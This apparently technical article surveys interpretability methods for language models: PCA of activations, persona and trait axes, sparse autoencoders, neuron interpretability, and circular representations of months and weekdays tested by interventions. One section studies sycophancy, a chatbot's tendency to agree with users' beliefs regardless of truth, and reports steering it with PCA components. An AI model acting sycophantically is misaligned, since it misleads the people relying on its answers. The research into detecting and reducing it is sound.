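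A probe can pass this check and still detect information that the system doesn't use. An experiment that Morris and colleagues designed to test a privacy defence shows this clearly. They added a small amount of random noise to text embeddings, then measured how well their method recovered the text and how well a search engine worked with the noisy embeddings. The overlap between recovered and original text fell to 13% of its earlier level, while search quality fell by only about 2%. The search engine hardly depended on the exact wording, even though their method could recover it from the embeddings without noise.

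## Principal components of language-model activations

A probe can only detect a property that an analyst has already thought of and labelled. PCA needs no labels, so researchers also use it to find the directions along which a language model's activations vary most. It ranks these directions by variance, but researchers have to work out what each one means.

### From 275 roles to a few hundred points

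In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how a chatbot's usual character, the helpful assistant, relates to the other characters the same model can play. They used three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B (the last number in each name is the parameter count in billions). Their procedure had five steps.

1. They drew up a list of 275 roles with the help of another language model. The list included people, such as a consultant and a gamer, and nonhuman characters, such as a ghost and a hive. Each role had five different instructions telling the model to play it.
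2. Under each instruction, the model answered the same 240 questions, for example "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" This gave 5 × 240 = 1,200 responses per role. The model also gave 1,200 responses in its default character.
3. Another language model judged whether each response was fully in the role, partly in it (still identifying as an AI but with some of the role's attributes) or not in it at all. The researchers kept the full and partial versions of a role separate, and dropped any version with fewer than ten responses.
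4. For each remaining version, they averaged the activations from a middle layer over all the tokens of its responses. The average is a single list of thousands of numbers, called a role vector.
5. They subtracted the mean of the role vectors and ran PCA on the 377 to 463 vectors that each model had produced.

Four components account for 70% of the variance among the role vectors in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These are small numbers for vectors with thousands of entries, and Lu and colleagues describe the "persona space" as fairly low-dimensional.

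But the averaging in step 4 removes most of the other variation before PCA starts. Suppose an activation varies with the role along one direction, with variance 1, and with the question along another, with variance 3. Among single responses, the role accounts for 25% of the variance. If every role answers the same questions, the averages all contain the same contribution from the questions. Subtracting the mean removes it, so the role accounts for 100% of the variance among the averages. The small number of components therefore describes differences between average characters. In 18,777 ordinary chatbot replies, Lu and colleagues found that the persona components held only 19.4% to 33.6% of the activation variance, depending on the model. They suggest that the rest has to do with the content and syntax of the replies.

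### Putting names to the components

Lu and colleagues named each component by looking at which role vectors pointed most closely in its direction and which pointed the opposite way. They guessed that the first component measured how much a character resembles the default assistant, because it had characters like bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other.

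The default character's position fits this guess. With each component scaled so that the two most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1, the character's average activation was only 0.03 from the end of the first component. On the other nine components examined, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

The three models have different coordinates, so their components cannot be compared directly. Lu and colleagues instead measured each role's cosine similarity with a component (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite) and correlated the resulting lists between models. For the first component, every pair of models had a correlation above 0.92. For the second, the correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.89. In both models, this component had swarms and hives at one end and teenagers and procrastinators at the other, which Lu and colleagues read as "collective" against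 "individual". Gemma's second component correlated with the other two at less than 0.61 and seemed to run from informal to systematic roles. Lu and colleagues put question marks after all three of their names for the third component, for which the correlation between Qwen and Llama was only 0.56 and neither model had much in common with Gemma.

PCA itself may cause part of this divergence. If two components explain nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate both within the plane they span. Two models can then have different second and third components even though each pair spans nearly the same plane.

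The study's design might also have contributed to the first component. In a "partly in role" response, the model by definition still identifies as an AI, so many roles contributed one vector closer to the assistant and another farther away. This would add variance along the first component. A second analysis makes it less likely that this split fully explains the result. Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 character traits, subtracting responses that avoided a trait from responses that showed it. The first component again had traits that developers want in an assistant, such as conscientiousness and calm, at one end and traits such as flippancy and bitterness at the other.

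Lu and colleagues also looked at the base version of Gemma, which was trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Its first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat version. They take this as a sign that the axes come from the original training text. However, the base model processed responses that the chat version had written instead of generating its own, so some of the similarity may come from the identical text.

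### Steering as a check on the name

If the first component measures closeness to the assistant, moving activations along it should change which character answers. Lu and colleagues mostly steered with a closely related direction, the average activation of the default character minus the average of all the vectors for roles played in full. In the middle layer of each model, this contrast vector had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component, which means that more than half of its squared length lies along the component. They report that the two directions worked about equally well for steering, and recommend the contrast vector because another model's first component might represent something else.

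They tested 50 roles from the assistant's end of the axis, such as lawyer and debugger. An unsteered model typically accepts such a role but still identifies itself as an AI. When asked for its name while playing a debugger, Qwen gave its real name and its developer. When steered away from the assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Steering in this direction made all three models respond as another character more often.

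This is much better evidence for the name than the list of roles, but only for one end of the axis. When steered away from the assistant, Qwen mostly produced human characters with invented biographies, Gemma more often produced nonhuman characters, and Llama produced both about equally often. Very strong steering made Llama's and Gemma's prose mystical and theatrical. The label "not the assistant" fits all of these results but doesn't identify what they have in common.

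Steering also gave better evidence about base models. Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the assistant as they completed the phrase "My job is to". The completions then described more therapists, consultants and similar helpers, and fewer religious or spiritual callings. The direction therefore affects what a base model writes, and it had some of its meaning before assistant training.

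Lu and colleagues then tracked each model's position on the axis during conversations with a second language model that played the user. Talk about coding or writing kept the model near the assistant's end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved it away. The content of the latest user message predicted much of the position (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but little of the change since the previous reply (0.10). The axis may therefore partly reflect the topic and tone the user has just asked for, as well as any lasting character.

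The later components have had no such test. Lu and colleagues say that understanding them properly would require steering experiments and quantitative evaluations.

### Personality traits and human judgements

Another way to check components is to compare them with people. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) studied 385 traits, each with two poles, such as warm and cold. They had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct respond to everyday scenarios as a person at each pole, then subtracted one pole's average activation from the other's to get a vector for each trait. The first three principal components of these vectors explained 37%, 22% and less than 10% of the variance, respectively.

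Pairs like knowledgeable–ignorant and diligent–lazy dominated the first component, and pairs like friendly–unfriendly and forgiving–vengeful dominated the second. Geng and colleagues named the components intellectual competence and social warmth. Psychologists had found similar axes in 1968 by asking people which trait words go together.

To compare the model with human judgments numerically, Geng and colleagues used 77 million ratings of fictional characters by volunteers. Two traits are close in the human data if characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and close in the model if their vectors point in similar directions. Over all 73,920 pairs of traits, the two measures had a correlation of 0.77. The correlation fell only to 0.71 when the researchers left out pairs within groups of near-synonyms.

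The human ratings affected the model's vectors in one way, because the prompts named characters whom the volunteers had rated as extreme on the trait. One prompt, for instance, told the model to be Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. Traits could therefore have ended up with similar vectors just because their prompts named the same characters. On the 220 traits where the researchers could compare prompts with and without names, the correlation was 0.78 with names and 0.64 without them, so most of the agreement does not depend on the names.

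However, the correlation concerns the whole table of traits, and Geng and colleagues matched the two leading components to warmth and competence by inspection. They also say they did not test whether the model uses this geometry. The finding is good evidence that Qwen's activations reflect which traits people group together, a regularity the model could have learned from text, but weaker evidence that warmth and competence are the two main quantities the model computes with.

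### Components that mix words and code

Components without clear names can also be useful for controlling a model. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user's beliefs, whether or not they are true. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, built 200 pairs of prompts from multiple-choice questions. Each prompt included a user's opinion and ended by choosing option A. Option A was the answer the user favoured in one prompt, and the answer the model had given when shown no opinion in the other. For each pair, they subtracted one prompt's activation from the other's. They then centred the 200 differences and ran PCA.

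They then translated the top ten components into words with the logit lens. A language model ends by multiplying its last activation by a fixed matrix, which gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix directly to a direction from an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. In all three models tested, the top tokens on one side of the components tended to be words like "reasoning", "fact" and "false". Those on the other side tended to be words of agreement like "indeed" and "sure", mixed with fragments of code such as "MockMvc" and ".DropDown".

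Chen and colleagues conclude that the components contain noise as well as information about sycophancy. The centring may be partly responsible, because it subtracts the average difference, which is the change all the pairs share. If giving in to the user shifted every activation by the same vector, centring would remove that vector, and PCA would find only differences between the pairs, such as their subject matter.

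To control the model, Chen and colleagues multiplied the part of each activation along the top 100 or 150 components by $\beta^2$ and the rest by $\beta$. Honest answers generally became more common as $\beta$ rose, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 over nine combinations of model and data set. When they kept only the part along the components, the strongest setting made some models produce almost no answers that counted as either honest or sycophantic. The components were therefore useful for control only in combination with the rest of the activation. Because 200 centred differences can have at most 199 components, the 100 or 150 they kept are more than half of the total, too many for a person to read as a summary.

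### How the prompts and the method shape the axes

The order of the components depends heavily on the list of prompts. For example, suppose a list produces 60 trait vectors of equal length, 40 along one direction and 20 along a perpendicular one, with half of each group pointing each way. The first direction holds 40/60 = 67% of the variance. If the analyst deletes 30 of those 40 traits, the other direction comes first, with 20/30 = 67%, although the model hasn't changed. Competence may have come out ahead of warmth in Qwen partly because the list had more words for it. In a newer Qwen model, Lu and colleagues' own list of 240 traits gave a different leading pair, calm against volatile followed by analytical against intuitive. The models and prompts also differed, so the lists may not be the only reason.

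PCA also forces its axes to be perpendicular, even when the directions a model uses for different properties are not. Suppose that a model represents politeness and formality along directions 60 degrees apart, and that the two vary independently and equally strongly. PCA puts its first component halfway between them, with 75% of the variance, and its second at right angles to the first, with 25%. An analyst would see one axis for "polite and formal" and another for "polite but informal, or the reverse", but neither matches the model's direction for politeness or formality. Straight axes fit even less well when the model represents a property along a curve, as it can with years, or around a circle, as it can with months.

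### Five features in a plane

When a model has more features than dimensions, there are too few perpendicular axes to give each feature its own. Superposition lets the model store the features in overlapping directions, and it relies on most features being absent most of the time. A text about cooking seldom mentions Roman law, so the directions for the two topics can overlap without causing much confusion.

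The standard example places five features in a plane. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 72 degrees between neighbours, so that the tips form a regular pentagon. Suppose that exactly one feature is present at a time, each equally often and equally strongly. The activations are then the five corners of the pentagon, and their mean is zero. Their horizontal coordinates are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so the horizontal variance is

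$$\frac{1 + 0.10 + 0.65 + 0.65 + 0.10}{5} = 0.5.$$

The vertical variance is also 0.5, and the same holds at every other angle. The covariance matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which stretches all directions equally. PCA has no reason to prefer any axis, and a program that runs it will return an arbitrary pair. Even a good pair could match only one of the five features, because no two of the arrows are perpendicular. If one feature becomes twice as common as each of the others, the tie breaks and the first component points along that feature, but the second matches none of the other four.

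A later layer can still identify which of the five features is present. The dot product of the activation with each arrow is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two opposite, so a threshold of 0.5 isolates the correct one. The explainer *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the two-neuron network as "simulating" a five-neuron one.

The drawback is interference between features. If the first and third features occur together, their arrows add up to a short arrow that points exactly along the second. Its dot product is 0.19 with each of the two features that are present and 0.62 with the one that is absent, so the same rule detects only the absent feature. Superposition works well only if such combinations are rare.

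### Widening the representation

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover features like these by expanding an activation instead of compressing it. It is a second network that an analyst trains on recorded activations of the first. For an activation $h$, it computes

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d,$$

where $f$ has many more entries than $h$. Each entry is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. Training lowers

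$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

with the columns of $W_d$ held at a fixed length. The penalty on the sum pushes most entries to zero. In the five-number autoencoder, the narrow layer limited what the code could hold. Here the layer is wide, and the limit is on how many of its entries can be active together.

For the pentagon, $h$ has two entries and $f$ has five. The encoder can take the five dot products, subtract 0.31 from each and replace negative results with zero. Only the feature that is present keeps a positive value, 0.69, which the network can rescale to 1. The decoder then outputs that feature's arrow, which matches the activation exactly. When the first and third features occur together, however, the sparse autoencoder makes the same mistake as the simpler rule, because the training penalty is smaller for one weak feature than for two strong ones.

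The number of features in real activations is unknown, so the analyst has to choose how wide to make $f$, and many of its entries may be useless. In 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2%, 35% and 65% of these features, respectively, never became active on a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million active features in the widest autoencoder.

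A working feature may be one that people can't name or that the model doesn't use. Sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can score about as well on common overall measures of interpretability as those trained on trained networks. A convincing description of a feature, like the name of a principal component, therefore needs to be tested by changing the feature or component and observing what happens.

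### A small part of the variance with a large effect

PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, and a sparse autoencoder also aims to reproduce as much of that variation as it can. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that starts from influence instead, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their "Jacobian lens" gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer:

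1. Run a thousand varied prompts through the model, and compute how a very small change to the activation at one layer would change the final activations at the same and all later positions.
2. Average these effects over positions and prompts. The result is a matrix $J$ that shows what a change at that layer typically does.
3. Multiply $J$ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores. Each row of the product is a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce one particular token, now or later.

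There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions overlap, as the arrows in the pentagon do. The researchers say an activation is part of the "J-space" if it is a positively weighted sum of only a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

They then tested how much of a concept's representation mattered when the model had to name it. For each concept, they recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activation just before it answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

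In the test, the researchers prompted the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they replaced the representation of the chosen item with that of another, such as soccer with rugby. Replacing only the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. The remainder's effect fell to zero when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

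The part with about a fifteenth of the variance had nearly all the influence on this answer. An analyst who chose between the parts by explained variance would have kept the wrong one. This shows the gap between variance and influence far more directly than a probe could, whether the probe succeeded or failed.

The result is somewhat less surprising because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on what the model writes. It also doesn't mean the other 93% is useless. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, although it struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, the model continued a passage in the correct tense while the word "past" was absent from the J-space. The word appeared there only when the question was about the tense itself. A direction's influence depends on the output being measured, so one with no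 effect on naming a sport may matter a great deal for grammar.

### The dispute over neurons

Sparse autoencoders are necessary only if a model's own units are too mixed up to read. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had largely been wrong to think they were. The essay is about neurons, the thousands of intermediate numbers that each layer of a language model computes from the activation. Each neuron controls how much of one fixed vector the layer adds back to the activation.

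The evidence that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts had looked strong. Cammarata recounts a 2023 study of a small one-layer model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same neurons scored 12. In InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, one well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer.

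Cammarata, who had worked on that network, now blames its architecture and the weak tools of the time. With newer architectural features and no change to the size or the training data, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles". His preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. On this account, much of what looked like arbitrary mixing is a neuron expanding from its original function into related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

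Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still count. Someone who sees only the finished "iy" neuron might well count two unrelated jobs. The neuron's training history reveals the connection, but it also makes it easier for the analyst to find a connection between almost any two things.

Two later publications on the same side of the debate used more specific tests. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what switches a neuron on and used the Jacobian lens to see what it adds to the activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program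 John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a readable neuron seldom contains a whole fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that in practical tests, neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering models. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

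Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons (about 7.8%) for each token in the selected parts of one Qwen model, and the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. In response, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed at once to keep the increase in loss within the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

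The critique weakens the hope that neurons with clear functions would make a large model easy to understand, because a person could know what every neuron does and still be unable to follow the thousands that contribute to a single word. It doesn't refute the claim that single neurons have clear functions, since it is based on the number of neurons, not on what they mean.

Even if each neuron had a clear job, the activations in Lu and colleagues' study would not be readable number by number. A model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which favors aligning features with neurons during training, much as the untilted clouds align the axes of a VAE. The activations that pass from layer to layer have no such preferred axes, because in principle rotating them and adjusting the surrounding weights need not change the model's output. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of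 its 32 layers, about 459,000 in total. They all add their vectors to activations with only 4,096 numbers, so most of those vectors have to overlap.

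## Circles and curves in projections: model knowledge, text statistics or artefact

If an analyst gives a language model twelve prompts that each end in the name of a month, and projects the activations onto two suitable principal components, the months form a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the 20th century in GPT-2. Over longer spans, years form an open curve. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations.

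A circle of months is much easier to name than the persona components of the previous section, but it has several possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once. The model may have learned that the calendar is a cycle and use this to count months. It could also have picked up the shape from how often words appear together in its training text, without ever counting months. Or the shape could come mostly from PCA, which produces waves and curves from many kinds of data.

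### A circle from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start with word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. An embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, learned only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. For words $i$ and $j$, the relevant quantity is

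$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\left(P_{ij} + P_iP_j\right)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding the two words together and $P_iP_j$ is what that probability would be if they were independent. A value of 1 means that the pair occurs three times as often as chance, and −1 means a third as often. Training approximately chooses the lists so that the dot product of two words' lists matches their entry in $M$.

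Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March have the same value as November and January. Each row of the 12-by-12 matrix is then the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front, which makes the matrix circulant. The table uses made-up association values and places the months 30 degrees apart on a circle.

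| Months apart | Association | Months at this distance | Cosine of the angle | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.87 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 2 | −0.87 | 1.73 |
| 6 | −1.5 | 1 | −1 | 1.50 |

With January at 0 degrees, February at 30 and so on, the cosines of the months' angles form a list. Multiplying January's row of the matrix by this list gives the total of the last column, 7.46, which is 7.46 times January's cosine of 1. For a month at any other angle $\theta$, the cosines of the months $d$ steps before and after it add up to $2\cos\theta\cos(30°d)$, so its row gives $\cos\theta$ times January's total, or $7.46\cos\theta$. The matrix therefore multiplies every entry in the list by 7.46, which makes the list an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. The list of sines is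 another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, 12 × 1.5 = 18, so the cosine and sine components together account for 2 × 7.46/18 = 83% of the variance. On these two components, each month has the coordinates $1.12\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, so the months lie on a circle. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, PCA may return a rotated pair of axes, but the months still lie on a circle. The other 17% of the variance belongs to faster waves, with three and five cycles per year.

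Other values would also give sines and cosines, as long as they depended only on the interval. The values determine only the order of the waves, and slow waves come first when the association falls off steadily with distance. The argument also applies outside language. In *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, Park (2024) connects the principal components of physical systems on a regular grid to the waves that fit the grid, provided no position is special.

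Years don't wrap around, so the calculation changes at the ends of the period. If the association falls exponentially with the number of years between two dates, the components are still waves, but the first completes only about half a cycle over the whole period. Plotting it against the second gives an open, bent curve. Karkada and colleagues use the same waves to explain why linear probes can read coordinates. Year numbers increase in a straight line, which a weighted sum of waves can approximate, with a smaller error for each faster wave included. The same approach works for a two-dimensional map, though the error falls more slowly.

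### The same shapes in Wikipedia and in a language model

Karkada and colleagues then built embeddings from 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles. The association between two months did depend mainly on the interval between them, and the embeddings contained the predicted circle of months and curve of years from 1700 to 2020. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, had similar shapes in its activations. Since the embeddings were built only from counts of how often pairs of words occur together, a circle of months is poor evidence that a model can do anything with the calendar.

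The curve of years had small kinks around the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years don't follow the general rule about intervals. "May" is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when computing the components of the embeddings. In Gemma, it fell on the circle of months when the prompt made clear that it was a month. Gemma also reads years digit by digit, so 1735 and 1835 had similar activations largely because they share three digits. For US states, the first component of Gemma's activations responded mainly to two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, and the geography appeared only in later components.

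The months form a circle even without direct evidence about pairs of months. The paper's abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the researchers instead edited the table of counts, which covers 25,000 words. They set all 144 month–month entries to the value expected by chance and left the rest unchanged. Embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word still placed the months in a circle in the right order, again without May.

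Other words make this possible, because many of them are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable $t$, the time of year. Word $i$ has a central season $t_i$ and occurs at time $t$ with probability

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\left(1 + g(t - t_i)\right),$$

where $g$ is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If season is the only thing that connects the words, averaging over the year gives

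$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\left(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\right).$$

The association between any two seasonal words then depends only on how far apart their seasons are, as it did for the months. The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the edit still changes only 144 entries and hardly disturbs the leading eigenvectors. An embedding with far fewer dimensions than words cannot match every entry, so it keeps mainly these eigenvectors. December and January end up close together because both are close to "ski".

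To check this explanation, the researchers built embeddings from only the months and a few other words, with the entries for pairs of months still set to chance. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle. When the researchers used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead, the months came out in no clear order.

### Waves from data without a cycle

PCA can produce oscillations from data that contain none, much as t-SNE and UMAP can produce false clusters. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) describes this problem in brain recordings. Oscillating components tend to appear when the signals are smooth or are copies of one signal shifted in time. Very different data sets can therefore have similar components, which makes it hard to say what a component means (Dyer and Kording, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, 2023).

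*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example. Many neurons respond with the same bell-shaped pulse $z(t)$, but the experimenters recorded them in different sessions, so neuron $i$ has a small time shift $\tau_i$. Its response is approximately

$$y_i(t) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t),$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of the response. Besides the pulse, PCA finds its slope $z'(t)$, which goes above zero and then below it, like one cycle of a wave. No neuron in the example oscillates.

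A random walk is an even starker case. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that moves in random steps through a space with many more dimensions than there are steps. Each step is nearly perpendicular to all the others, so the squared distance between two positions is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them. The geometry again depends on the interval, and the components are again waves. After $t$ of $n$ steps, the position on component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, and that component holds a share of

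$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variance, or 61% for the first and 15% for the second. With $\theta = \pi t/n$, the first two coordinates are proportional to $\cos\theta$ and $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. The second is a quadratic function of the first, so a completely random path appears as a smooth parabola.

The random walk can serve as a null comparison because it shows what the same analysis gives when the interesting explanation is false. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein used it to study the path that a network's weights take during training. In two image-recognition models, the variance of this path was spread over the components much as it is for a random walk with a steady drift. Earlier work had found that two components hold most of the variance of such paths, but this may not mean that training is a simple process.

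An analyst could test the curve of years by running PCA on a random walk with one step per year and comparing the shapes and the shares of variance. If they match, the curve supports only the claim that neighbouring years have similar activations. The kinks at the world wars would be better evidence of something more specific, since nothing in a random walk ties bends to those dates.

For the months, there are at least three useful comparisons:

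- Twelve unrelated activations, all equally far apart, would have 11 equal components, so any two would hold 18% of the variance, compared with 83% in the worked example.
- Shuffling the labels tests the order. Any twelve points have some order by angle around their centre, and the chance of calendar order, in either direction and from any starting month, is 2 in 11!, or about 1 in 20 million. For seven weekdays it is only 1 in 360. Seven points have up to six components and therefore 15 pairs of axes, so an analyst who looks through all the pairs could have a chance of up to 4% of finding the weekdays in order by luck.
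- A random walk that has to return to its starting point would give a circle. This comparison is the hardest to beat, because it produces both the order and the closed shape.

The circle is therefore very unlikely to be an accident of labelling. But the picture shows little more than that each month resembles its neighbours, with December next to January.

### Changing the day inside the model

Label shuffling can rule out chance, and the edited word counts help explain where a circle comes from, but neither can show whether the model uses the circle. The model can still compute with a shape inherited from text statistics, because training can adapt later layers to any representation that earlier layers provide.

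Engels and colleagues tested whether models use their circles, with questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give, so having the circles is evidently not enough to do this arithmetic.

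For the two models that could do the task, the intervention had three steps.

1. Fit a linear map from the top five principal components of the activations to a circle, so that each day or month has its own angle.
2. In a question about, say, Monday, set the position on the circle to Thursday's. Replace everything else in that activation with its average over all the questions, so that no other trace of Monday remains there.
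3. Let the model continue, and compare its scores for the answer that fits Monday and the answer that fits Thursday.

In the early layers, this changed the scores almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. It usually worked better than swapping all five components. The researchers also tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. This is good evidence that later layers can take the day from the circle, but it doesn't show how they do the sum. They might rotate the angle by two days, or use it only to identify the day and then calculate in some other way.

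### August as the number eight

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" by rotating around the calendar or by adding ordinary numbers first. If it rotates, the result should be a position on a circle of twelve, and sums of 3 and 15 would have the same representation because both lead to March. If it adds first, it would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February, so sums of 3 and 15 would have different representations.

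The researchers located a small subspace in the middle layers that carries the result of the calculation at the last token of the question. They then copied its contents from calendar questions into plain addition prompts. When the contents came from "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14 (6 + 8), or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, even though both answers are March. When the contents of "6+8=" were copied into a calendar question, the model answered "February".

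The calendar circle was present at the name of the month throughout the model. At the last token, it appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, although the model had combined the month and the interval by layer 18. This account also helps explain some wrong answers. The model got questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, but the copied contents still gave the correct sum, 30, in 63% of trials. In those trials, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the number into a month.

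The addition does use circles, but they represent numbers. The model represents a sum by its position in cycles of length 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, 4, 14 and 24 share a position on the cycle of length 10, and the longer cycles distinguish them. Feucht and colleagues traced much of this computation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%.

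These findings are compatible with the earlier intervention. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the name of the day or month, where the circle may represent which day or month the question mentions, whereas Feucht and colleagues looked at where the model does the sum. Their result covers one model and questions that count forwards. Other models may well work differently, as may this one when it has to count backwards, for example to find the month four months before July.

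### Between Monday and Tuesday

A curve drawn through seven points also suggests that the positions between them are meaningful. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven weekdays and moved Llama's activations along it. The most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two days instead, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

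They did this in layer 28 of 32, close to the output, where changing the activation changes the answer fairly directly. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the movement in layer 2 of the same model. There the output hardly changed near each weekday and then changed quickly on the way to the next, as if there were seven separate states with little between them.

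The space between two days might represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues later found similar shifts for clock times, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size.

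They then asked the model to complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation halfway to the next day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size in a different direction, which they had derived by contrasting late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the circle.

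Sentences that were uncertain about the day did not fill the gaps between weekdays on the circle either. With a sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed near the angle of one of the two days. In excerpts from web pages, the weekdays formed seven separate groups after the researchers subtracted the shift that the surrounding text gave to all seven. Weekdays are discrete, so these results may not carry over to continuous quantities such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues did not test.

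## Maps of clusters made with t-SNE and UMAP

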